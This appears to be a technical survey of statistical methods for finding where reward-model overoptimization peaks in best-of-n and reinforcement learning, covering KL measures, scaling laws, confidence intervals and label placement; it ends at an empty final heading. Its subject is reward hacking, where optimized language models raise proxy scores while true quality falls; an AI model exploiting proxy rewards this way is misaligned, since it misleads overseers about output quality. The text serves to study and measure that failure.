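# Adaptive and sequential designs for finding the peak of a reward overoptimization curve

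## The curve, its peak and what human labels measure

A reward overoptimization curve plots the true quality of a language model's outputs against how strongly a procedure has optimized them for a high score. The score comes from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train to predict which of two responses a person will prefer. Up to a point, raising the score improves the outputs. Beyond that point, the score keeps rising while the outputs get worse, a decline researchers call overoptimization. Finding the peak of the curve is a statistical problem because people have to judge the outputs, and their judgments cost money. Methods differ in which outputs they send to human raters and in whether they use early judgments to choose which outputs to send next.

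### Proxy reward and true quality

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual three-step recipe. Developers train a language model to follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model. In an early case at OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*) paid people to choose between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on the choices, and the number it outputs for each summary is the proxy reward. The true quality is what the raters think of the summaries, averaged over many posts.

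The reward model's scores can diverge from human preferences because the model was trained on a limited number of comparisons, from a fairly narrow range of summaries. Stiennon and colleagues optimized a series of models to different strengths and had raters compare each one's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and under the strongest optimization the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model gets more proxy reward even on new prompts, but proxy reward only approximates what people want.

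Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy equal to true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting harder on this proxy still raises true quality, only more slowly than the proxy suggests. A fall in true quality therefore requires a different kind of error. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) locates the damaging errors among the highest-scored responses. One proxy it analyzes ranks most responses correctly but reverses the order of the very best few. Results with this proxy look acceptable under light optimization, but under heavy optimization nearly every selected response comes from the region where the proxy is wrong, and the win rate collapses.

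### Two ways to optimize, and how to measure strength

Best-of-n is the simpler way to optimize. The system draws n responses to a prompt, scores them, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It requires no training, and a larger n means stronger optimization. A large n takes a lot of compute. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) went up to n = 12,500 on 1,000 prompts, and generating and scoring the responses took about 700 GPU hours.

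Reinforcement learning samples responses from the model, scores them with the proxy reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the quantity to maximize is r - β log(π/π₀), where r is the proxy reward and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and starting models give the response. A smaller β allows stronger optimization. Checkpoints saved during training can also provide different optimization strengths.

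To put settings on one axis, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. Take a response from the optimized model, compute the log of the probability that this model gives it, and subtract the log of the probability that the starting model gives it. The average over many responses is the KL. It is zero when the two models are identical. After reinforcement learning, developers estimate it from samples. For best-of-n there is a formula, with natural logarithms:

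KL = log n - (n - 1)/n

The derivation starts by ranking the possible responses to a prompt by proxy reward, on a scale u from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. One draw from the starting model has a uniform rank. The highest of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, the form that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses. Under that density, log u averages -1/n, so log(nuⁿ⁻¹) averages log n - (n - 1)/n. The result doesn't depend on the prompt or the reward model, so calculating the horizontal position of a best-of-n setting requires no labels.

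The formula is only an upper bound on the true KL. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true KL can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The error comes from drawing the same response more than once. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n - 1)δ, which is less than 0.002 for n = 30 and δ of one in a million. Long free-form answers should easily stay below that probability, unlike one-word answers.

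Gao and colleagues plot quality against d, the square root of the KL, because KL behaves like a squared distance. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, study a gentle reweighting of a fixed pool of items towards high proxy reward. They prove that the gain in quality is Ad + Bd² plus smaller terms (they write d for the KL itself; here it is the square root). A measures how closely proxy and true quality move together, and B measures how the curve starts to bend. Their tests stop at a KL of 0.10, below the 0.19 of best-of-2, so the theorem supports using d for the early part of the curve but doesn't establish the curve's shape near the peak. They also warn against treating a negative B as a forecast of decline.

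A value of d also means little without the method that produced it. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in quality. In the summarization work, best-of-512 had a KL of 5.2, while three models trained by reinforcement learning with β of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 had KLs of 3.8, 9.4 and 19. But quality can fall almost immediately. In a training run for legal reasoning, *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports accuracy of 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while proxy reward rose throughout and the KL stayed below 0.01. Those figures come from only 84 held-out examples, but the full run gives stronger evidence. Of 320 examples, the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4.

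The amount of preference data also matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the quality gain. The limit grows with the square root of either the KL or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller, so more KL stops raising it once the KL exceeds that logarithm. A developer who retrains the reward model should expect to search for the peak again.

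### From votes to log-odds

Raters in these studies mostly compare. They see two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and that pick is one label. The Bradley-Terry model turns such picks into a scale. It assigns each competitor a score and assumes that i beats j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^-(rᵢ - rⱼ))

Equivalently, the log-odds of a win, log(P/(1 - P)), equal the difference in scores. A gap of zero means a 50% win rate, and a gap of one point means about 73%. *WebGPT* (2021) uses this conversion for its reward scale. For a small gap g, the win rate is close to 1/2 + g/4, so a gap of 0.1 gives a win rate of about 52.5%. Because only differences matter, the starting model's score can be set to zero.

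The scale lets us compare two competitors through their results against a common opponent. Stiennon and colleagues' raters preferred the summaries of a small model trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. In log-odds these are 0.45 and -0.28, a gap of 0.73, so the small model should win about 67% of direct match-ups between the two. This prediction relies on the assumption that a single scale describes raters' choices across all the posts. With many competitors, analysts fit all the scores at once by logistic regression. Ties need a convention, and *GenAI Arena* (2024), which ranks generative models by public vote, counts each tie as half a win for either side.

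Suppose N independent labels compare a setting with the starting model, and the setting's true win rate is p. The observed win rate has variance p(1 - p)/N. A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 - p)) times as much, so multiplying the variance by the square of that factor gives a variance of 1/(Np(1 - p)) for the estimated log-odds. This is 4/N at p = 1/2 and 4.4/N at p = 0.65, so 4/N is accurate enough over the range that matters here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the more careful Wilson interval for win rates, but its advantage is at win rates near 0 and 1.

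The standard error is then 2/√N, which is 0.2 with 100 labels and 0.1 with 400. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) collected 275 human judgments for one match-up, which gives a standard error of 0.12 in log-odds, or three percentage points of win rate. But the judgments came from 150 pairs of responses, most of them shown to two people, and two opinions on the same pair are not independent evidence about the models. If the two people always agreed, the standard error would be nearer 0.16.

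Besides sampling error, there is disagreement between raters. Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%, and simulate it by flipping a quarter of the labels in their training data. Random flips at that rate in an evaluation would move every win rate halfway back to 50%, so detecting the same difference would take four times as many labels.

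Collecting more labels does not average out some errors. The summarization models had learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length cut raters' preference for them by about five percentage points. The reward model had a stronger bias toward length than people did. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 63% of the time. A curve built from such labels measures the preferences of these raters under these instructions.

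### The worked curve

It helps to have one curve with known numbers. Let quality, in log-odds over the starting model, be

R(d) = d(0.78 - 0.25d)

The two coefficients are invented for illustration. Gao and colleagues fitted the same functional form to best-of-n in synthetic experiments that used a large reward model in place of human raters.

| n | d | R, log-odds over the starting model | Win rate over the starting model |
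|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 61.4% |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 63.5% |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.598 | 64.5% |
| 32 | 1.58 | 0.608 | 64.8% |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.596 | 64.5% |
| 128 | 1.96 | 0.57 | 63.8% |
| 1,024 | 2.44 | 0.42 | 60.3% |

The slope, 0.78 - 0.5d, reaches zero at d* = 1.56, which corresponds to n of about 30 and a 65% win rate over the starting model. Quality falls back to the starting model's level at d = 3.12, where n is roughly 46,000. Best-of-4 already achieves three quarters of the gain at the peak.

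### Four meanings of "finding the peak"

People trying to find the peak may have quite different goals, and a labelling plan that suits one goal can waste labels when used for another.

Someone studying how the peak moves as reward models grow wants a small error in d* itself, because the peak's location is the result. An error of 0.3 in d* matters to them even if nobody would notice it in the outputs.

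A developer choosing a setting to ship cares about value loss, the quality given up by missing the peak. Keeping this loss small is much easier than locating the peak precisely. On the worked curve, missing d* by e lowers the log-odds by 0.25e². An error of 0.3 therefore reduces the log-odds by 0.0225, or about half a percentage point of win rate, and any n from about 12 to 85 does at least that well.

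Naming the best of K settings with stated confidence is much harder. Suppose we want to claim, with at most a 5% chance of error, that n = 32 is the best of the eight settings in the table. It beats n = 16 by only 0.010, a direct win rate of 50.3%, and it takes about 150,000 direct comparisons to put a gap that small two standard errors from zero. Adding candidates makes the task harder still. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a platform for ranking language models by public vote, reports that in a test of how often its confidence intervals cover the true Bradley-Terry scores, the intervals widened as the number of models grew. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier theory showing that the number of labels needed to find an approximate maximum depends on the tolerance one accepts, while the number needed to recover an exact top group depends on the gap between the lowest setting in the group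 and the highest one outside it.

Lastly, a team may only need to show that the peak has been passed, meaning that some setting is reliably worse than one with less optimization. The gap between n = 32 and n = 1,024 is 0.19, which a few hundred direct comparisons can detect. If the curve has a single peak, this also shows that the peak lies below 1,024. That doesn't locate the peak precisely, but it is enough for an alarm.

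### Fixed, sequential and adaptive designs

A design is a plan for which settings to label and how often. In a fixed design, the experimenter chooses both before collecting any labels. A sequential design collects labels in stages and uses a rule to decide when to stop. An adaptive design uses the labels collected so far to choose which settings to label next. Many designs are both sequential and adaptive, but some are only one. Labeling all settings equally until one is clearly best is sequential but not adaptive, while splitting a fixed number of labels into two rounds and concentrating the second around the first round's best setting is adaptive but has no stopping rule. *Chatbot Arena* uses an adaptive sampling rule to pick which models to compare next, but the rule is designed to estimate every pairwise win rate well, and most of those aren't needed to find a peak.

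An experimenter who checks the results after every batch and stops as soon as a gap looks convincing will declare false winners more often than the nominal error rate, unless the stopping rule allows for the repeated looks. Raters can also change their standards between rounds, which in an adaptive design may look like a difference between settings. Stiennon and colleagues guarded against this by including the same baseline comparison in most batches, and the preference rate in that comparison stayed roughly constant.

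The main dispute is over how much to assume about the curve. If the two-coefficient formula holds for human raters, labels at a few widely spaced settings are enough to determine the whole curve, including its peak. The opposing view is that the formula is a poor basis for deciding where to collect labels, because it was learned from reward models standing in for people. On this view, it is safer to assume only that the curve has a single turning point, or to assume no shape at all and collect the extra labels this requires. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* gives a mathematical argument for a single turning point in the case of best-of-n.

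## Fitting one formula to the whole curve

Estimating quality separately at each setting reveals little near the peak. Even with 400 labels per setting, the standard error is ten times the gap in quality between n = 16 and n = 32 on the worked curve. But if quality follows a formula with two unknown coefficients, labels from every setting help estimate those coefficients, and the experimenter can then calculate the peak from them algebraically.

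### Where the formulas come from

Gao and colleagues found human labels too expensive for measuring whole curves, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train language models to follow instructions. A language model wrote pairs of responses, and the researchers always labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

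Scoring now cost only compute, so they could measure the curve almost anywhere. Two formulas fitted what they saw, one for each way of optimizing:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α - βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α - β log d)

R is the average gold score, set to zero for the starting model. The coefficients α and β differ for each method and each reward model, and this β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty. In the second law, which is easy to miscopy, the logarithm is of d, the square root of the KL, and the whole bracket is multiplied by d.

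Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n law after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. They then tested it by running best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the law accurately predicted the new gold scores. Few scaling formulas in this field have passed a test on data collected after they were proposed.

### Where each law puts the peak

At the peak the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α - 2βd, which gives

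d* = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the derivative of d log d is log d + 1, so the slope is α - β - β log d. It reaches zero when log d = α/β - 1, which gives

d* = exp(α/β - 1), with height βd*

The height simplifies because α - β log d* equals β. Both results hold only if β is positive; otherwise the curve has no peak. On the worked curve, α = 0.78 and β = 0.25 give d* = 1.56 and a height of 0.61. In one appendix plot, the paper labels its predicted maximum scores α/2β, which is the peak's location, not its height, so anyone using numbers from that plot should check whether they are locations or heights.

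| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak d* | α/(2β) | exp(α/β - 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | βd* |
| Quality is back at the starting level at | 2d* | 2.72d* |
| Share of the gain lost at 1.2d* | 4% | 2% |

Each law has only one shape. With x = d/d*, the first is the peak height times x(2 - x), and the second is the peak height times x(1 - log x). The two coefficients are therefore equivalent to the peak's location and height, and the rise of the curve determines its fall. Assuming that the rise determines the fall is a strong assumption, and all the method's efficiency comes from it.

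### What the formula buys

Dividing the best-of-n law by d gives R/d = α - βd, which is a straight line in d. Labels at n = 4 and n = 1,024 help estimate that line, so they help locate a peak near n = 30 even though neither is close to it.

The settings do have to cover a wide range. Suppose raters compare each of four settings with the starting model, 400 times each, and the experimenter fits the law by least squares. With n = 4, 16, 64 and 1,024, the standard error of β on the worked curve is 0.058. With n = 2, 4, 8 and 16 it is 0.198, and the narrow design would need nearly 12 times as many labels to match the wide one. Between n = 2 and n = 16 the curve is still mostly rising and its bend is hard to see under the noise. (The best placement is a matter for response-surface designs.)

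A fitted law also predicts quality at untested settings, which is useful when a large n takes hundreds of GPU hours. In reinforcement learning, one training run may cover the whole range of KL values. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended on the KL a model had reached and not on the strength of the KL penalty, so a stronger penalty worked like stopping early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings.

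Gao and colleagues also use the law to predict what happens if developers retrain the reward model k times during optimization. If the coefficients stay the same and distances add up across rounds, the score becomes d(α - β log d + β log k). The peak then moves to k times its old distance, and its height also grows by a factor of k. They don't expect this to hold for large k, and nobody should, but a list of separately measured settings couldn't provide such a prediction.

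### How uncertain the fitted peak is

A fitted curve can pass close to every point and still give a poor estimate of the peak's location, d*, because d* is a ratio of two estimates. If the denominator β could be close to zero, the ratio could be very large. Lye and Hirschberg point out in *Ratios of Parameters* that a ratio of normally distributed estimates has no finite mean or variance.

The usual way to get a standard error is the delta method, which replaces the ratio by a straight-line approximation around the estimates. Let Vα and Vβ be the variances of the estimated coefficients and C their covariance. For best-of-n,

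SE(d*) ≈ √(Vα - 4d*C + 4d*²Vβ) / (2β)

In the wide design above, the standard errors are 15% of α and 23% of β, but only 9% of d*. The errors in α and β largely cancel in d* because a curve that starts more steeply must also bend more to pass through the same points.

The delta method goes wrong when β is imprecise, because it divides by the estimate of β as if that were the true value. Fieller's interval avoids the division. Take any candidate location θ. The fitted slope there is α - 2βθ, a plain sum of two normal estimates, with variance Vα - 4θC + 4θ²Vβ. Keep θ if the slope is within 1.96 standard errors of zero:

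(α - 2βθ)² ≤ 1.96²(Vα - 4θC + 4θ²Vβ)

The 95% interval consists of every θ that passes, meaning every place where the curve could be level. The table compares the two methods for a study whose estimates are exactly 0.78 and 0.25.

| Settings, 400 labels each | Delta method, d* | Fieller, d* |
|---|---|---|
| n = 4, 16, 64, 1,024 | 1.28 to 1.84 | 1.36 to 2.06 |
| n = 2, 4, 8, 16 | 0.01 to 3.11 | above 0.94, with no upper limit |

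In the wide design, Fieller's interval runs from about n = 16 to n = 185, and the delta method's runs from 13 to 80. Fieller's extends to larger n because a slightly smaller β would put the peak at a much larger n.

The interval in the second row is unbounded because β is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. This happens exactly when β is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so that the data are compatible with a curve that doesn't bend down at all. Fieller's set contains every location above 0.94 and also some negative values of θ, which correspond to curves that bend upwards and have no peak. With still weaker data, it can cover every number. An unbounded interval is the right answer here, because those 1,600 labels can't show that a peak exists. The delta method returns a bounded interval from the same labels, which a reader would take as evidence of a peak.

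Lye and Hirschberg (2004) used simulations to compare the two methods for the turning point of a quadratic. Fieller's interval could contain the true turning point far more reliably unless the squared term was estimated very precisely. With human ratings, estimates of the bending are commonly imprecise. In the study by Choi and colleagues, 25 to 53% of the intervals for the bending coefficient B included zero, depending on the dataset, though the study's gentle optimization is closer to the narrow design than the wide one.

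For reinforcement learning, d* depends exponentially on α/β, so an analyst can compute Fieller's interval for α/β and then transform its endpoints. Suppose α/β is 2 with a standard error of 0.3, and β is estimated precisely enough for the simple interval to be adequate. Then d* is 2.7, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.9. The corresponding interval in KL, which a developer would monitor, is 2.3 to 24.

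A third option is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the labels with replacement, refits the curve and records the peak. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one for a different scaling law, on the grounds that the delta method understates uncertainty with only 18 measurements per fit. The analyst has to decide what to do with refits that have no peak, which would be about one in ten in the narrow design. Dropping them without saying so would understate the uncertainty, as the delta method does.

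### Synthetic runs as a prior

An experimenter who already knew roughly where the peak was could locate it with fewer human labels. Gao and colleagues found that both best-of-n coefficients change smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could hold α constant across all sizes and let only β vary. A team could run the cheap synthetic experiment at several sizes, estimate the coefficients for the size it plans to use, and use them as a prior for the human study.

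The prior should be on the location of the peak, α/(2β), rather than on α and β separately. Gao and colleagues' scores are in units of the gold model's standard deviation, while human labels give log-odds. Changing the units multiplies both coefficients by the same number, which cancels in α/(2β). The size of the language model seems to have little effect on the location, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

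How much such a prior contributes depends on the labels. Suppose the synthetic runs put d* at 1.6, plus or minus 0.3. If we weight each source by its precision, using the delta method's standard errors for simplicity, the labels get about 80% of the weight in the wide design and the prior gets 20%. In the narrow design the prior gets almost 90%, so the "human" estimate of the peak comes mostly from the synthetic runs.

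Choi and colleagues tested how well coefficients carry over between sets of human ratings, though not from a gold model to people. They used coefficients from one dataset to predict the gains in another. In all three transfers they tried, the borrowed coefficients predicted better than assuming no gain, and adding ratings from the new dataset improved the predictions each time. In the transfer from summaries to translations, the error fell from 0.0436 to 0.0259. Their combined estimate gave the new data a fixed weight of 75%, which seems a sensible default for a human study too.

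A prior also has to account for the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues did not see as clean a pattern as for reward model size. Aouad and colleagues have since found one for the height of the peak. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score rose linearly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For their smallest proxy, this fit had an R² of 0.992, but log M without the square root did almost as well, at 0.990. The law describes only the peak's height, so it doesn't supply a prior for d*.

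They found each peak by taking the best value on a grid of n up to 8,192, without fitting a curve. That works with a gold model, whose scores are easy to get. With 400 human labels per setting, it would overstate the peak's height by around 0.1 in log-odds, because several settings near the peak are almost equally good and this method picks the one whose labels happened to be most favorable.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that write out their judgments as text. How long these reward models were trained strongly affected the quality of the models optimized against them, and a reward model saved partway through training sometimes did better than the finished one. A prior based only on parameter count would not account for the effect of training duration.

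### How far to trust the formula

Gao and colleagues report that they chose the formulas by experimenting with all their curves, and someone who tries enough formulas will find one that fits. They also left out two proxies below 3 million parameters, which barely beat chance and were off the trend. For best-of-n, the test at n = 60,000 is good evidence for the formula, since they had fixed it before collecting those data. But the sixty-fold increase in n raises d, the variable they used to fit the law, by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. The law for reinforcement learning had no such test. They checked that fits to low-KL data extended to higher KL, but they had already seen the high-KL data when they picked the formula.

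In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested the reinforcement learning law on methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. They trained models of three sizes with three such methods and seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 judge the resulting summaries. Win rates rose and then fell, and the law fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in KL. This supports using d as the axis, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well.

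Two formulas that fit equally well can give different peaks. Fitting the reinforcement learning law to the exact values of the worked curve at n = 4, 16, 64 and 1,024 gives a curve within 0.05 of every point. That is half the standard error with 400 labels, so no check of the fit would reveal a problem. Yet the fitted peak is at d = 1.40 (n of about 18), while the true peak is at d = 1.56 (n of about 30). This shift of 0.16 is larger than the delta method's standard error of 0.14, and neither that method nor Fieller's accounts for it, because both assume the formula is correct. The value loss is below 0.01, so the shift matters only to someone studying the location of the peak.

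The reinforcement learning law also fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues knew this and tried to repair it. Replacing log d by log(1 + d) gives a finite slope but extrapolated much worse. They also tried d(α - βdᵞ), which has a third coefficient γ, and the best fits had γ close to zero, where the formula becomes practically the same as the logarithmic one. (With γ = 1 it is the best-of-n law, so a single family contains both.)

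There is a theoretical reason to take the failure seriously. The ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reweights responses by the exponential of their proxy reward. The early-curve formula from Choi and colleagues, Ad + Bd², is based on this reweighting and has a finite slope at the origin. That slope, A, equals √2 times the covariance between true quality and the standardized proxy reward. This matters only indirectly for the peak. Labels from very weakly optimized models can pull the fitted law away from the points near the top, so it's safer to leave those labels out of the fit.

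Because KL isn't comparable across optimizers, Gao and colleagues fit best-of-n and reinforcement learning separately. The two methods look much more alike when proxy reward replaces KL on the horizontal axis, although reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak. Choi and colleagues recently measured the mismatch by training a model on preference pairs and comparing it with ideal reweighting at the same KL, scoring both with a separate reward model. The trained model achieved about half the gain. A prior from synthetic best-of-n runs is therefore no use for a human study of reinforcement learning.

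### Derivations and rival laws

No one has derived the downward half of either law. Choi and colleagues' theory covers only the start of the curve, and Aouad and colleagues' upper limit doesn't require a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term to responses unlike any the reward model saw in training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reaches a similar view by elimination. It proves that a proxy whose errors are independent of true quality and rarely extreme produces no overoptimization, and it finds that real reward models rarely make extreme errors. The likely cause is therefore errors that depend on quality, but this argument doesn't imply a quadratic or a logarithm.

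For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, replace the formula with a race. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both kinds of score are normally distributed, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. The top score among n draws is then roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones are more spread out, the incorrect ones catch up at

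n* = exp((μc - μw)² / (2(σw - σc)²))

At n*, the two top scores cross, but accuracy may peak at a somewhat different n. The formula's coefficients have a clear meaning, and the researchers estimate them without correctness labels by fitting two overlapping normal distributions to the proxy scores. But n* is again an exponential of a ratio. With a gap of 1 between the means, reducing the difference between the standard deviations from 0.4 to 0.3 raises n* from about 23 to about 260.

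*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works from the average true quality of responses at each proxy-score rank instead of using a formula for the curve. Its results mainly concern extrapolation to larger n. The outcome of best-of-n depends mostly on the top 1/n of responses by proxy score. If a reward model goes badly wrong only on the top one in 100,000 responses, the errors can change average quality by at most 1% of its full range at n = 1,000, which is too little for human labels to detect, but by up to 63% at n = 100,000. In one of the paper's simulations, the curve was still rising at n = 512, although the theory showed that it must eventually fall back to its starting level.

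They advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest pool of responses sampled. The success at n = 60,000 doesn't contradict this, since it shows that Gao and colleagues' reward models had no such hidden defect, and another team's might. The formula is much more reliable between labelled settings than beyond them, so a team relying on it should label at least one setting well past the expected peak, even though nobody would deploy that setting.

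## Response-surface designs and where they place labels

Fitting a formula doesn't determine which settings to label. Statisticians have worked on that choice since at least 1951, when *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions* (Box and Wilson, 1951) described how to find the best operating conditions for a chemical process. The approach, now called response-surface methodology, uses simple approximations that only have to hold near the current settings, so it doesn't need a formula for the whole curve. The experimenter moves the settings as results come in.

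The experimenter starts at the current operating conditions. NIST's *Single response*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, advises fitting a straight-line model there, because those conditions are probably far from the best ones and the response won't curve much over a small region. The fitted line shows the direction in which the response increases, and the next experiments move that way. Near the peak, a straight line no longer fits well, and NIST's *Optimization Designs* recommends switching to a quadratic, whose maximum estimates the optimum. Further experiments around that estimate refine it.

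With only one axis, such as n in best-of-n, going uphill just means raising n until quality stops improving. Even that takes many human labels. On the worked curve, quality rises by 0.26 between n = 2 and n = 8, and with 400 labels at each, this difference is still less than two standard errors from zero. Box and Wilson expected their methods to suit fields where experiments run in sequence "and the error fairly small". Box also recalls, in *Product Design with Response Surface Methods*, that industrial results often arrived within days, hours or even minutes, so planning everything at the start made little sense. Rounds of human labelling are slower and much noisier, and a team may only manage two or three. The choice of settings within each round therefore matters more than it did in a chemical plant.

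Optimal design theory provides a way to calculate where to place labels. Pronzato (2008), in *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems*, distinguishes three quantities an experimenter might want to minimize: the error in the coefficients, the error in the estimated optimum, and the loss from using the estimated optimum in place of the true one. On a quadratic, missing the peak by e lowers the value by βe², so the expected loss is β times the mean squared error in d*. A good design for locating the peak is therefore also good for choosing what to ship, but the best design for estimating the coefficients can be quite different.

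### The error in the peak is an error in a slope

Take the best-of-n law, R(d) = d(α - βd), and let α̂ and β̂ be the fitted coefficients. The fitted slope at the true peak is

ŝ = α̂ - 2β̂d*

If the fit were perfect this would be zero. The fitted slope falls by 2β̂ for each unit of d, so it reaches zero at a distance ŝ/(2β̂) from d*, and that is where the fitted curve has its peak. For reasonably precise estimates,

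SE(d*) ≈ SE(ŝ) / (2β)

On the worked curve 2β is 0.5, so any error in the slope causes an error twice as large in d*. To locate the peak, we need to find where the curve is level, which we can't determine from its height at a single point. Placing all 1,000 labels at n = 30 would fix the height at the peak to within about 0.06, but a quadratic that starts at zero and passes through that height could have its maximum anywhere above n of about 4.

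Bunching labels on either side of the peak is only slightly better. The slope midway between two settings is the difference in quality divided by the distance between them, so a short distance magnifies the noise. With 500 labels each at n = 16 and n = 64, the standard error of d* is 0.59.

In *D-optimal Designs for Quadratic Logistic Regression Models*, Fackle Fornius (2007) worked out the best designs for yes-or-no outcomes whose log-odds are quadratic in the setting, as they are on the worked curve. She tried four curves of different heights and widths. For estimating the location of the maximum, the best design always placed half the observations at each of two settings, equally far on either side of it, and none at the maximum. On the curve she calls "high-wide", the chance of success is 88% at the maximum and 32% at those two settings. For estimating all three coefficients, the best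 designs used three or four settings, and for the two low curves one of these was the maximum.

Her calculations assume large samples, but she also simulated small ones. On the "low-wide" curve, where the probability of success never exceeds 12%, the theoretically best three-setting design with 100 observations produced usable estimates in only 35% of simulations. Designs with seven or eight settings did so in 97 or 98%. With three settings, the fit breaks down if any setting shows only failures. This problem doesn't affect designs with hundreds of labels at win rates of 50 to 65%, but it is a good reason to simulate a design before collecting labels.

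### The best two settings up to n = 1,024

Unlike Fackle Fornius's setup, overoptimization experiments start with one known point on the curve. R measures improvement over the starting model, so R(0) = 0 without any labelling. That leaves two unknown coefficients, which two labelled settings are enough to determine.

Call the settings a and b, with a below b and b below 2d*, and let yₐ and y_b be the measured log-odds. The quadratic through the origin and these two points has a slope at d* of

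ŝ = -A·yₐ + B·y_b, with A = (2d* - b)/(a(b - a)) and B = (2d* - a)/(b(b - a))

If a share w of N labels goes to a, the variance of this slope is (4/N)(A²/w + B²/(1 - w)). It is smallest when w = A/(A + B), which gives a standard error of 2(A + B)/√N.

To choose a and b, suppose the largest n the budget allows is 1,024, which gives b = 2.44. Minimizing A + B over a then gives a = (√2 - 1)b, or about 0.41b. This corresponds to d = 1.01, which lies between n = 6 and n = 7. With n = 6, A is 0.48 and B is 0.60, so 44% of the labels go to n = 6 and 56% to n = 1,024. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is 0.069 for the slope and 0.14 for d*.

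| Settings | Split of 1,000 labels | Standard error of d* |
|---|---|---|
| n = 2, 4, 8, 16 | equal | 1.00 |
| n = 16, 64 | equal | 0.59 |
| n = 4, 16, 64, 1,024 | equal | 0.18 |
| n = 30, 1,024 | 41% and 59% | 0.16 |
| n = 6, 1,024 | 44% and 56% | 0.14 |
| n = 46,000 | all at one setting | 0.04 |

Most of the improvement comes from including n = 1,024. With that setting included, the position of the other setting matters surprisingly little, and even labels at the peak do nearly as well as labels at n = 6. Because the curve's value at the origin is fixed, its height at n = 30 helps to show how steeply it rose.

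The best design depends on the coefficients the experiment is supposed to estimate. Chaloner's 1989 work on Bayesian design for turning points addresses this by averaging the expected error over a prior instead of relying on a single guess. Here the dependence matters little, because the two settings are the same for any peak beyond b/2, and only the split between them depends on d*. If the true peak were at d = 1.3 (n of about 14), the ideal share at the lower setting would be 20%, and at d = 1.8 (n of about 68) it would be 52%. Keeping the share at 44% would raise the variance by 23% in the first case and 3% in the second.

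The standard errors in the table come from the delta method, so their accuracy depends on how well β is estimated. Plassmann and Khanna (2007), in *Assessing the Precision of Turning Point Estimates in Polynomial Regression Functions*, found that the method approximated the exact distribution of a turning point poorly when the standard error of the squared term's coefficient was half the size of the coefficient, and much better when it was an eighth. In the design with n = 6 and n = 1,024, the standard error of β is 28% of β, which falls between those two cases. Fieller's interval for d* runs from 1.37 to 2.12, or from n = 17 to about n = 245.

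### Labelling only where the curve returns to zero

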